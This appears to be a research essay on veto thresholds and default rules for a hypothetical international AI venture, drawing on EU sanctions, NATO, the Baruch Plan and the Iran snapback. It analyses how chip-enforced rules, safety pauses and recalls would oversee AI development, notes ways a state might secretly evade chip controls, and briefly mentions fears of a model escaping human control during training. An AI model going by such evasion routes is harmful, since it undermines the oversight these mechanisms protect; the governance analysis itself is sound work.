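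Ziarul de Gardă's *UE a prelungit oficial sancțiunile împotriva Rusiei* relays a *Financial Times* report that Azerbaijan had made Usmanov's removal a condition for freeing two French prisoners. An Azerbaijani diplomat confirmed that his country wanted him off the sanctions list but denied trying to influence the decision. If the report is right, a country outside the EU obtained a concession from all 27 members by pressuring one.

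On 22 September the members took Usmanov and another billionaire, Mikhail Fridman, off the sanctions list. Luxembourg had sought Fridman's removal. In exchange, the members renewed the remaining listings for 36 months. The Insider's *EU extends Russia sanctions for three years* reports that Ireland, then chairing the Council, called this a "difficult compromise". The deal eliminated five intermediate renewals at which a member could have made another demand.

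Latvia had resisted longest. Vetoing the compromise would have ended the sanctions on everyone else, so its veto gave it little leverage. Latvia and Estonia abstained, according to Großwald's *Council Renews the EU's Russia Individual Listings for 36 Months* (2026), and the three Baltic states put both men on their national lists. The Brussels Times' *EU members extend Russia sanctions but delist two oligarchs* (2026) reports that Belgium abstained too.

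### Ways round a holdout

Abstention is the simplest way round a veto. In EU foreign policy, a member that abstains with a formal declaration doesn't have to apply the decision, though it still commits the Union. If the members abstaining this way make up at least a third of the states and a third of the population, the decision fails. In 2022 Austria, Ireland and Malta used such abstentions to avoid paying for lethal weapons for Ukraine. Orbán's absence from the room in December 2023 similarly avoided a veto, but he could still object at each later stage of the accession talks.

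Abstention works when a government dislikes a decision but can tolerate it. A government holding out for a concession has no reason to abstain until it gets one.

Under enhanced cooperation, nine or more EU members can use the EU's institutions to adopt a measure that binds only them, once attempts to agree as a whole union have failed. In most fields a qualified majority must authorise this, but in foreign policy every member must agree. In 2011, 25 states used the procedure to create a single patent without Spain and Italy, which objected to its language rules. Both countries sued and lost, and Italy later joined.

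A smaller group can still contain a holdout. In 2013, eleven EU states obtained permission to introduce a common financial transaction tax through enhanced cooperation, but all eleven had to agree before adopting it, and they never did. The EU also used enhanced cooperation for the €90 billion loan to Ukraine, but Hungary could still block the related budget change.

Members can also act outside the organisation. In December 2011 Britain refused to accept a change to the EU treaties on budget discipline without safeguards for its financial industry. In March 2012, 25 of the 27 members signed a separate treaty instead, and Britain did not get its safeguards. In 2025, after Hungary refused to endorse joint texts on Ukraine, the other 26 leaders issued them in their own names. This worked for statements of support, but the 26 could not open a cluster of accession talks or renew EU sanctions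 without Hungary.

NATO has used similar methods. In February 2003, France, Germany and Belgium refused to let the alliance plan the defence of Turkey before the Iraq war. The other members moved the question to a committee that did not include France, and Germany and Belgium then dropped their objections. In June 2024, Hungary promised not to block NATO's plan to coordinate military aid to Ukraine, on condition that it would not have to supply money or personnel.

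The EU took a more forceful approach to Russia's central bank reserves. It had frozen about €210 billion of them, including €185 billion at the Belgian securities depository Euroclear (Euronews, 2025), under sanctions that needed unanimous renewal. On 12 December 2025 the Council instead used Article 122 of one of the EU's founding treaties, which lets a qualified majority adopt measures suited to a difficult economic situation.

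*Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (Council of the EU, 2025) therefore justifies the freeze largely by the economic harm that Russia could do to Europe if it recovered the money. The freeze is supposed to end only after Russia has stopped its war, paid reparations and ceased to pose a serious economic risk. Ending it also requires a qualified majority, normally 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65 percent of the EU's population. Previously, a single government could have released the money by refusing to renew the freeze.

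Kreilinger's *Article 122 TFEU* (2025) argues that avoiding unanimity undoubtedly sped up the decision to freeze the Russian central bank's assets, but warns that outvoted members might retaliate by vetoing other matters. Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta accepted the freeze but reportedly insisted that it should not become a precedent. Orbán called it unlawful, and others also objected to its legal basis. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the freeze is really foreign policy and so violates the treaties. Russia's central bank has asked an EU court to annul the regulation, according to Global Sanctions' *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets* (2026).

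### Does unanimity slow and weaken decisions?

*Institutional Reform and Decision-Making Efficiency in the European Union* (Heiner Schulz and Thomas König, 2000) examined thousands of Commission proposals from 1984 to 1995 and found that they passed faster when the Council could use qualified majority voting, while greater involvement of the European Parliament slowed them down. The comparison covers ordinary legislation, and governments may have kept unanimity for the subjects that were hardest to agree on anyway.

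There is less evidence that a reluctant member usually dictates the content. For *The European Union Decides* (2006), Robert Thomson and colleagues asked experts what each government wanted on 162 disputed issues in 66 legislative proposals. A model that predicted a compromise between everyone's positions, weighted by their power and how much they cared, was more accurate than models built around the formal voting procedure. But most of these proposals needed only a qualified majority, so the finding is weak evidence about a determined holdout in foreign policy.

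EU sanctions against Russia show that unanimity is achievable but can require concessions that give a member reason to block later decisions. The EU adopted 20 packages between February 2022 and June 2026, all by unanimity, according to EEAS's *Russia’s war of aggression against Ukraine*. The 27 states sometimes agreed within days. But to obtain Hungary's consent to an oil embargo in June 2022, the others exempted oil delivered by pipeline. The exemption allowed Hungary to keep depending on oil from the Druzhba pipeline, and four years later Hungary blocked the €90 billion loan over that oil.

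Defenders of unanimity reply that it protects small states and makes governments more likely to carry out what they have agreed. Luxembourg has about 0.15 percent of the EU's population and could hardly affect a population-weighted vote, but under unanimity it helped get Fridman off the list. Latvia's experience in the same negotiation shows that a small state gains little from a veto if it would suffer most from having no decision.

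The argument about compliance has some empirical support. *The Paradox of Compliance* (2007), by Thomson, René Torenvlied and Javier Arregui, found that states were more likely to break EU directives when they disagreed with the content and had little discretion in applying it. The study did not compare unanimity with majority voting, but outvoted states are likely to disagree with what the majority adopts. In September 2015 the EU outvoted Hungary, the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Romania on relocating 120,000 asylum seekers. Hungary accepted none under the scheme. In 2020, long after the relocation period had ended, the EU's highest court ruled that Hungary, Poland and the Czech Republic had broken the law.

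### Buying consent to a training run

In an AI venture, a holdout could ask for money, chips or model weights in return for approving a training run. It could demand more once the venture had built its data centre, because delay would then be expensive. If the $20.6 billion cluster that Abecassis and colleagues project for 2028 lost its value evenly over five years, it would lose about $340 million a month. A delay as long as Sweden's would cost about $7.5 billion, more than their estimate for the training run. The venture could reduce this loss by using the cluster for other work.

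A member that held out over weight release would have less bargaining power, because the others could still deploy the model and would pay only for the additional benefit of release. Giving every member a veto over release therefore costs less than giving every member a veto over training.

What a member receives for its consent would also affect safety. Money does not make the model more dangerous, but extra chips could help a member build a rival system at home, and each holdout given the weights would be another government able to publish the model on its own. The founders should prohibit trading weights for consent and set each member's share of computing time in the charter, so that members cannot bargain over it.

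They should also worry about members that sell sincere objections. Suppose one government's evaluators discover a flaw that would cost that government 20 and people outside the venture 500. A payment of 25 would persuade the government to vote yes, and the outsiders would bear the harm. An independent safety board whose consent no member can buy would be especially useful in such cases. The members could still use a separate agreement to compensate a state for a local cost, such as a data centre's strain on its electricity supply.

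The venture could reduce what one member can demand for its vote by requiring eight of nine votes for a training run. A single holdout could then obtain nothing, and two holdouts would have to cooperate, each knowing that the venture could settle with the other. A secret ballot might help, because a buyer could not be sure which members had kept their promises. Under unanimity, a successful vote would reveal that every member had voted yes, even if the ballot were secret.

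The venture could also vote less often. Like the EU's 36-month renewal, a three-year budget and ceiling for training runs would remove many chances to demand concessions. But members would know much less about a run planned for the third year than about one planned for the first. They could settle money and computing shares for all three years but let the safety board stop a run if new tests justified it.

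A member with essential resources could hold out even without a vote. The Netherlands has the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, and it could delay export licences if its partners refused its terms. Long-term supply contracts and a stock of spare parts would help against such pressure. So would a requirement to publish every agreement connected with a vote, including promises by or to countries outside the venture, because the US sale of fighters to Turkey and the reported Azerbaijani demand both involved concessions outside the formal decision.

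## What should happen when members cannot agree?

A holdout has the most power when the other members urgently need a decision, and how urgently they need one depends on what happens while they wait. When a decision must be unanimous, any member can do nothing and keep a training run stopped if it needs approval to proceed, or keep it going if it needs agreement to stop. The founders of an AI venture therefore have to choose both the number of votes each decision takes and its default, meaning what happens if the members decide nothing.

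### The most cautious member and the most tolerant one

Suppose nine members disagree only about how much risk to accept. The first would accept a 1 percent chance that a training run causes a disaster, the second 2 percent, and so on up to 9 percent. The table shows the greatest risk at which the run would go ahead under each default.

| Votes needed | If the run needs approval | If the run continues until members vote to stop it |
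|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 5% | 5% |
| 6 of 9 | 4% | 6% |
| 7 of 9 | 3% | 7% |
| 8 of 9 | 2% | 8% |
| 9 of 9 (unanimity) | 1% | 9% |

With a bare majority, it makes no difference whether a training run stops or continues by default when members cannot agree, because the middle member decides either way. Each extra vote required increases the difference between the outcomes under these two defaults. Under unanimity, the most cautious member sets the limit on risk if the run needs approval, and the most tolerant member sets it if the run continues until they all agree to stop. A high threshold protects the default, so a state must know what the default is before it can tell whether a veto would make the venture safer.

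If the founders required unanimity for every decision, the members could be stuck with an early mistake. All nine might approve a training run when tests put the risk at 1 percent. If new tests put it at 8 percent and seven members wanted to stop, the other two could keep the run going.

Approvals that expire would prevent this. If each one lasted three months, the seven could decline to renew it. But a holdout could also refuse to renew in order to bargain, as single governments used the EU's six-monthly sanctions renewals to do.

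### Chips that obey signed rules

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) works through these choices for a proposal to add a security processor, in a tamper-resistant casing, to the chips that train and run AI. The processor would enforce rules, such as a ban on training models above a certain size unless they pass safety checks. States would use the system to control chips around the world, but a joint venture could apply the same decision rules to its own computers.

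In the basic design, a few major states or blocs act as approvers:

- Each approver has a secret digital key for signing rules. The chips accept new rules only if every approver has signed them.
- Each set of rules expires, for example after three months. A clock in the chip keeps track, and the chip locks down if it has no valid rules when the time runs out.
- If the approvers can't agree on new rules, a smaller group, such as a majority, can extend the old ones.

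The expiry date makes everyone install the latest rules. Without it, a state could let the others adopt a stricter update and then be the only one still able to do what the update prohibits. The first rules might expire after only a month, so that engineers could quickly correct mistakes.

The old rules are the default, because a majority can extend them but only all the approvers can tighten them. Aarne and Petrie conclude that the most risk-tolerant approver would largely determine how strict the system was, and that adding approvers would generally make it more tolerant of risk. They accept this because it prevents some states from using the rules against others.

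Without the option to extend, the default would be a lockdown, and any approver could demand concessions by threatening not to sign. In a lockdown, expensive computing clusters would stand idle and users would lose access to deployed models. Aarne and Petrie worry most about a state that has secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips. That state could refuse to sign, which would disable everyone else's chips while it kept using its own.

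Choosing how many approvers must agree to extend the old rules is hard. If one is enough, that approver could publicly sign a stricter update but secretly extend the old rules for some of its data centres, where the chips could not detect the update. If a majority is required and there are only three approvers, two could threaten the third with a lockdown. Some people might welcome that threat as a way to make a reluctant state share the benefits of AI or accept more safety measures.

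Aarne and Petrie suggest some partial remedies. Chips could report which rules they are running, although a state might hide some chips and claim they were lost in transit. The devices that hold the secret keys could also be designed not to sign two conflicting sets of rules, but this needs more research.

### All approvers or *k* of *n* votes

The main alternative to approval by everyone is *k*-of-*n* voting, in which new rules need *k* of the *n* votes and some states may have more votes than others. A state without enough votes for a veto could no longer stop the others from tightening the rules. But the others could also vote to slow the type of chip or model that one state mainly uses, perhaps to force it to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on enough votes for a veto. These states might give up the veto if they were unsure which of them the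 others would want to outvote, since each would then gain some protection against domination by another. Smaller states could form a bloc and share a single approver's vote.

Aarne and Petrie also argue for accepting the veto, because if any approver can halt AI research, it continues only with the consent of all the major states. That may be justified for a technology that could endanger everyone. They think this would be especially feasible if research and deployed models ran on separate chips. The veto would then apply to the research chips, while the deployment chips could fall back on a stricter "baseline" set of rules that let them serve users but not do research. During a deadlock, a hospital could keep using its AI system, and a holdout could block only the development of new models.

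However, the baseline rules would be very difficult to build into early versions of the technology, and Aarne and Petrie doubt that major states would accept an indefinite ban on their frontier research. A venture could get much of the same effect without special chips by training and deploying models in separate data centres. It would still have to decide whether its researchers could use deployed models during a deadlock, because models that write code can speed up AI research.

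Another option is a ratchet, under which the rules start out very strict and can only become looser. After a serious accident, for example, states might ban all large computations and then permit one kind at a time. If every approver had to agree to each change, the most cautious one would determine how far the rules were loosened. But nobody could tighten a rule that turned out to be too loose, or require users to install a security fix.

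Aarne and Petrie have doubts about enforcing rules through chips at all. They think an agreement in which states only verify each other's behaviour would probably be more stable, because a state that caught another cheating could respond at once without first having to unlock its own chips.

### A draft treaty for a halt

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) applies a stricter default. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that building superintelligence with current methods would probably lead to human extinction. The paper's draft treaty would govern a halt in AI development rather than a joint project. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, somewhat fewer than DeepSeek used for its R1 model, and require approval for runs between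 10²² and 10²⁴.

An Executive Council, initially consisting of the United States and China, would decide by consensus. Without consensus, nothing would change. Because the treaty begins with a ban, the more cautious state could block any relaxation of the limits, but the more tolerant state could also block stricter limits when new evidence supports them.

If waiting would be a security risk, the draft would let the Director-General of the treaty's technical body immediately change the limits on training runs, unmonitored groups of chips or research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, so either state could end it by refusing. Scientists would have a month to present their evidence, but they could not overrule a government for longer. The article that creates this power doesn't prevent the Director-General from reissuing the same change on the 31st day, so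 an AI venture's charter should settle whether that is allowed.

Starting a run is also harder than continuing one. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve each run in the monitored range in writing, so either country could block it. During a run, the technical body could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. But each council member can veto the technical body's decisions, and the draft makes no explicit exception for pauses. The state whose run was paused could apparently veto the pause and resume the run. A venture that copied these rules would need to exempt safety pauses from the veto.

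A fixed limit on computing can become looser even when the members change nothing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after two years of deadlock, developers could use 10²⁴ operations to train a model that would originally have needed 9 × 10²⁴. They could match R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴, after about 15 months. The draft restricts research partly to prevent this. A joint venture would do such research itself, so its computing limits should fall automatically unless the members vote to keep them.

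The institute's approach would be harder to apply to a joint project. A default of no change keeps dangerous models from being trained during a halt, but in a joint project it could mean that a run never starts, that a run under way continues, or that a dangerous model stays in use. Scher and colleagues suggest that a cautious, globally monitored AI project might be one condition for ending the halt. The states would then need different defaults.

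### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 the United States representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities and license the rest. In the speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto the punishment of a state that broke the rules.

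His main argument was that a violator could get a bomb while the Council's members argued and did nothing. A country starting from nothing might need several years to build one. But once the authority had built plants around the world, a state that seized a plant could have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

Even governments friendly to the United States had doubts. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", and Time's *The Inflexibles* reported that Britain, Canada and the Netherlands were unhappy with American inflexibility. On 30 December, however, the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted ten to none to adopt a report containing the clause, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining.

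Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* that the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, objected that the clause contradicted the UN Charter and would undermine the Security Council. But Gromyko agreed that the inspectors could make appropriate decisions by majority vote. Kihss described punishment as the only major point of disagreement.

Baruch argued that only a state planning to break the rules would want a veto over punishment. The Soviet Union replied that even a state that followed the rules might need protection from a hostile majority. According to a 1949 New Zealand parliamentary paper, it complained that the authority would be an American-dominated trust with a majority the United States could always count on. The commission's vote of ten to none gave the Soviet Union some reason for this concern.

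The default during the transition also favoured the United States, which would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the system of control was working. The Soviet Union wanted an early ban. If the parties had failed to agree that the controls were ready, the United States would have kept its bombs.

The plan went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had the veto that Baruch wanted to restrict. The Council did not adopt the plan, and in March 1947 it asked for a second report. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

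A different voting rule might not have saved the plan. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* notes that Stalin had already started a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb, and quotes Gromyko's later judgement that Stalin would never have given it up. The failure is therefore weak evidence that states always refuse to give up a veto over punishment, but it shows that an AI venture can't count on removing such a veto once members have it. Gromyko's concession also suggests that members may accept majority decisions on inspections more readily than on penalties.

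### The Iran snapback

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal handled punishment differently, leaving the Security Council's vetoes in place but changing the default. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the Council agreed to lift sanctions. The United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) reports that members voted unanimously for the resolution. If any party to the deal formally complained that Iran was seriously breaking it, sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council adopted a resolution to continue the relief.

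Normally Russia or China could protect Iran by vetoing new sanctions. Under the "snapback" procedure, they would have needed nine votes to stop the sanctions from returning, and the United States, Britain or France could have vetoed the attempt. Russia and China may have accepted this because the punishment would fall on Iran and not on themselves, whereas Baruch's clause could have applied to the Soviet Union.

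In August 2025, France, Germany and Britain started the procedure for restoring UN sanctions on Iran. On 19 September, a resolution to continue the sanctions relief got four votes in favour, from Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia, with nine against and two abstentions (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). A week later, Russia and China proposed extending the 2015 resolution by six months, which failed by the same margin (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*). The UN Secretariat considers that the sanctions returned on 27 September. If restoring sanctions had required a new resolution, the nine opponents would have had just enough votes to pass it, but Russia or China could have vetoed it.

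The deadline also influenced the decision. The 2015 resolution was due to expire on 18 October, along with the power to restore sanctions. The three European governments offered to extend the resolution if Iran cooperated with inspectors, addressed concerns about its uranium and returned to serious negotiations. Russia argued that Iran had made real progress, including a new agreement with the inspectors on 9 September. France answered that Iran still had not disclosed the location of 450 kilograms of enriched uranium. A later expiry date would have given the two sides more time to settle the dispute.

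The snapback restored the sanctions by default, without a vote, but it did not settle whether they were valid or secure the cooperation needed to supervise them. Russia and China deny that the three governments triggered it properly, and Iran calls it void. By June 2026 the committee that supervises the sanctions was still not working normally. Russia demanded a vote on whether even to hold a meeting about it, and lost by 11 to 2, with two abstentions (United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*).

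An AI venture could adopt a similar rule under which users would lose access to a deployed model 30 days after several members reported a serious danger, unless the members voted to keep it. The venture could enforce this more easily than the UN can enforce sanctions, as long as it controlled the computers running the model. But the Iran rule let one party start the 30-day period and one permanent member block the Council from continuing sanctions relief. If a venture gave each member both powers, any member could force the withdrawal of any deployed model. The venture should therefore require several members to start the period and let a supermajority keep the model. A safety board should also be able to suspend access immediately, because 30 days may be too long to leave a dangerous model in use.

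### Thresholds and defaults for six decisions

If the largest contributor insists on a veto, the founders could limit it to decisions to start training runs, deploy models or release weights. Blocking any of these leaves things as they are, and the members can vote again later. A veto over pausing or recalling a model is more dangerous, because the contributor could keep the model running when most members want to stop it.

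The table shows one possible arrangement for nine equal members and an independent safety board. The exact thresholds could be adjusted, and the largest contributor's veto would be added to them.

| Decision | Votes needed | If members do not agree | Reason | Who would dispute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a run | Seven of nine, plus the board's consent | The run does not start | One or two holdouts cannot block it | States afraid of falling behind a rival |
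| Continuing a run | Five of nine every three months, within the original limits | The run pauses and staff save the model | No single member can hold an expensive cluster hostage | Cautious members that expect to lose each vote |
| Pausing a run | The board alone, or any three members for up to 30 days | The board's pause continues until it is satisfied; the members' pause ends unless five vote to extend it | A saved run can resume, but a few members should not be able to delay it indefinitely | The states paying for idle computers |
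| Deploying a model | Six of nine, plus the board's consent | Users keep the previous model | They lose only the improvement while testing continues | Firms and ministries waiting for the new model |
| Recalling a model | The board can suspend it at once; any three members can force a vote, and keeping it takes six of nine | Access ends after 30 days and users return to an earlier model | A state that relies on the model cannot protect it with a veto | Members whose public services depend on it |
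| Releasing weights | Eight of nine, plus the board's consent; all nine for the most dangerous models | The weights stay with the venture | Release is permanent, but unanimity makes sense only if a wrongful release is vastly worse than a wrongful block | Supporters of open models, and states that want a veto over every release |

The rule for continuing a run would probably cause the most argument. A cautious state might join only if it could stop a run it considered dangerous, but under this arrangement it would need the support of the board or two other members to pause one. The founders could reassure it by requiring the board to examine any member's evidence within a few days and give its reasons to all nine members. They could also give more members the power to block the next increase in scale than have the power to stop a run already under way. None of the six thresholds should fall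 after a delay, the way some of Intelsat's did after 60 days, because waiting does not make a model safer.

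## Does a veto slow AI while programmes outside the venture continue?

When too few members approve a training run, the venture doesn't train the model, but a company or state outside it still can. Sceptics therefore argue that a veto does little to slow AI and mostly changes who leads. If the outsiders are less careful than the venture, the veto could make the world less safe. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, made a similar case for the United States to move quickly. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes him as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts."

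### How much time a veto buys

Suppose a veto holds up the venture's next model for *T* months and the nearest outsider is *L* months behind. The outsider will have an equally capable model *L* months after the venture would have had one without the veto. The world gets its first such model when the veto ends or the outsider catches up, whichever comes first, so the veto delays it by the smaller of *T* and *L*.

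If a veto lasts 12 months (*T*) and the venture leads the outsider by 4 (*L*), the veto delays the world's frontier by 4 months, and the outsider then leads for the other 8. A 3-month veto delays the frontier by its full length, and the venture stays ahead. A safety board that needs six weeks for extra tests would reduce the venture's lead only a little, but a member that holds out could reduce it far more. Sweden waited almost 22 months to join NATO, and a veto that long would put the same outsider ahead for almost 18 months.

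The outsider's lead might also outlast the veto. If the members blocked one run but the venture's researchers kept working, the venture could perhaps return to the front as soon as the veto ended. If all its work stopped, it would resume eight months behind and stay there unless it progressed faster than the outsider. Repeated vetoes add up in the same way, so three three-month vetoes use up nine months of lead unless the venture regains some in between.

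This calculation assumes that the veto doesn't affect how fast the outsider works. If the outsider moves at a fraction *s* of its usual speed, it needs *L*/*s* months to close the gap, and the delay becomes the smaller of *T* and *L*/*s*. With a four-month gap and a year-long veto:

- At half speed, the outsider takes 8 months to catch up and leads for 4.
- At a third of its usual speed, it catches up just as the veto ends, so the world gets the full 12 months.
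- At double speed, perhaps because researchers and investors have left the stalled venture, it catches up in 2 months and leads for 10.

If a veto stalls the venture, outside developers that have been copying it might slow down too. Developers can train a model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation, but this helps less once they have caught up with the best model available to copy. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the United States, with roughly sixteen times China's training compute, would lead China by 13 months without distillation. Distillation cuts that lead by about half. If this is right, Chinese developers might find it much harder to pass a stalled venture than to follow an active one.

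Theft would have the opposite effect. If the venture had trained a model and its members had blocked only its deployment, an outsider that stole the weights would immediately have the same model.

### How far behind the outsiders are

The lag depends on who stays outside. If the venture left out some of the leading American companies, it might lose its lead within weeks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led its index of AI capabilities for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that no other model has led for much more than three months. Companies may keep their leads for longer than models do, however, because a model can lose first place to a newer one from the same company.

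If the venture included all the American companies, its nearest rivals would probably be Chinese. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind. On the tests DeepSeek had reported, the model seemed only two months behind. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that are not public, so its figure is probably more accurate. *How far behind are open models* likewise suggests that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large as public tests show.

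The lag also varies by ability. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that this unsettled American officials and executives, who had taken comfort in estimates of a 6-to-12-month lead. A week later, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 was far behind at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. In another test, the American models took full control of the target in about 20 of 41 cases and Kimi K3 in none. If members vetoed a model because it could hack, the lag in hacking would matter more than the lag in building websites.

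A veto over releasing weights should also be compared with the best models that anyone can download. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model must score strictly higher than the closed one it is catching up with. If a venture at the frontier had refused to release its weights, the public could therefore have expected an equally capable open model about four to six months later. Epoch AI thinks the true gap may be larger, partly because companies do not always release their best closed models.

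*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), looks only at hacking. It estimates that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, which AISI treats as weaker evidence because it ran fewer of them.

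The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's estimate comes closest to the sceptic's scenario. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If China paused too, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. By this estimate, bringing China in would lengthen the lag about fourfold, and a veto could then delay the venture for a year or more without it being overtaken.

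More recent estimates disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap at about 3 percent, the smallest on record. VietnamPlus' *Trung Quốc đang thu hẹp khoảng cách về AI với Mỹ* adds that the gap was about 15 percent at the start of the year, and that Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University in Beijing puts the lag at two to three months. A 3 percent gap on a test could take a week or a year to close, so the percentages cannot replace estimates in months. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported that export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation could increase the lag to as much as nine months.

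| Estimate | Lag in months | Delay from a 12-month veto | Months the outsider then leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, in VietnamPlus | 2–3 | 2–3 | 9–10 |
| Epoch AI, open weights | 4, or 6 on the stricter test | 4 or 6 | 8 or 6 |
| AISI, open weights, hacking only | 4–7 | 4–7 | 5–8 |
| Scher and colleagues, US-only pause | About 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Epoch AI, Chinese models since 2023 | 7 on average | 7 | 5 |
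| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Ahmed, possible future lag | Up to 9 | Up to 9 | 3 or more |

On all these estimates, a year-long veto would cost the venture its lead. A veto of two months would not.

### Does it matter who gets there first?

A veto is not necessarily harmful just because the venture loses its lead. If the outsider would build its model either way, blocking the venture's run removes one of two dangerous projects. A sceptic of the veto also has to show that the venture could make the outsider's model less dangerous by having its own model first.

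Suppose the venture's run has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster and an outsider's later run has a 10 percent chance. If the two risks are independent, the total risk is 11.8 percent when both runs go ahead and 10 percent when members permanently block the venture's run. But if the venture could use its model to halve the risk from the outsider's run, the total would fall to 6.9 percent and the veto would be a mistake. With these figures, the venture should proceed only if going first would reduce the outsider's risk from 10 percent to less than about 8.2 percent.

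Cybersecurity is the clearest case in which going first helps. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers can download similar open ones. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners for this purpose before releasing it publicly. According to Epoch AI, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Some of those disclosures may have had other causes, but the increase suggests how much defenders could lose if a veto withheld a model from them for longer than the lag.

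A venture could avoid this loss by voting separately on access for defenders. Members could then block a public deployment while still letting a few hundred security engineers use the model. This would not help if members vetoed training because they feared the model would escape human control during it, since defenders would then have no model to use.

### Keeping outsiders behind

Forethought's draft treaty would restrict programmes outside the venture. Members could train a model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations only if the venture approved, and they would have to let inspectors check that the model can't do much of the work of AI research by itself. Non-members would have to stay below the same limit to remain in good standing, which would entitle them to a share of the profits and a promise that nobody will use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the limit would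 lose all trade related to AI. If these terms worked, the venture's closest outside competitor would be a country that had refused them, and it would have to build advanced AI without the best chips.

But 10²⁷ operations is a generous limit. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 1/170 of the limit. The model still scored almost as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released less than six months earlier. A country could therefore keep its promise and still follow close behind the frontier. Forethought expects the venture to adjust the limit as training methods improve, but the venture would probably have to lower it far below 10²⁷ before the ban slowed its nearest rivals.

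The venture could also increase its lead with training runs three or ten times larger, as Forethought proposes. Forethought thinks even being able to pause for a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. If a sixteenfold compute advantage gives a 13-month lead, as the Institute for Progress estimates, and each doubling adds the same amount of time, a threefold increase would add roughly 5 months and a tenfold increase roughly 11. Distillation might halve these gains.

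Larger runs would also bring powerful AI sooner. A venture that built a model 11 months early and then held it back for 11 months would not have delayed the frontier, although its staff would have had 11 months to study the model. Forethought accepts earlier AGI in exchange for more control over when to stop. Members that want a veto because they think AI is advancing too fast may object to this trade-off.

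Governments can also hold back their rivals directly. 80,000 Hours argues, in reply to people who think the United States can't risk slowing down, that China keeps up only with American help, above all American chips. If that is right, American policy partly determines how far China lags, and the United States could tighten its export controls before agreeing to a pause. If Ahmed's nine-month figure is correct, the effect would be real but too small to cover a year-long veto.

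### Members that leave

A veto might also slow AI outside the venture if rivals follow its example. If nine governments stopped an expensive training run and published the test results that alarmed them, a rival might check its own model for the same problem and pause as well. But the members may have to keep the most alarming results secret, and a rival that sees only that the venture has stopped has more reason to speed up.

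Members could also lose patience and leave. Forethought suggests that America's allies could threaten to build a rival project, an "Airbus for AGI", if the United States refused to share control. A member could make the same threat inside the venture after losing several votes. It would gain more by leaving once it expected the vetoes to last longer than its own programme would take to catch up. Catching up might take only a few months for a member that had kept its researchers and computers at home, and people returning from the venture would bring the venture's methods with them. The ban on outside training would make catching up take longer, but only if members had obeyed it before leaving.

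No AI venture has existed long enough to test this. The record of other bodies suggests that members may bypass a veto without leaving. After Britain's veto in 2011, for example, a group of EU members signed a separate treaty and stayed in the EU. Members of an AI venture could similarly train a blocked model together elsewhere. The veto would then delay the model by the time they needed to set up the new project, and the objecting member would have no vote over what they did with the model.

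### The pauses of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors (a large *L*), which means it now accepts the sceptic's reasoning.

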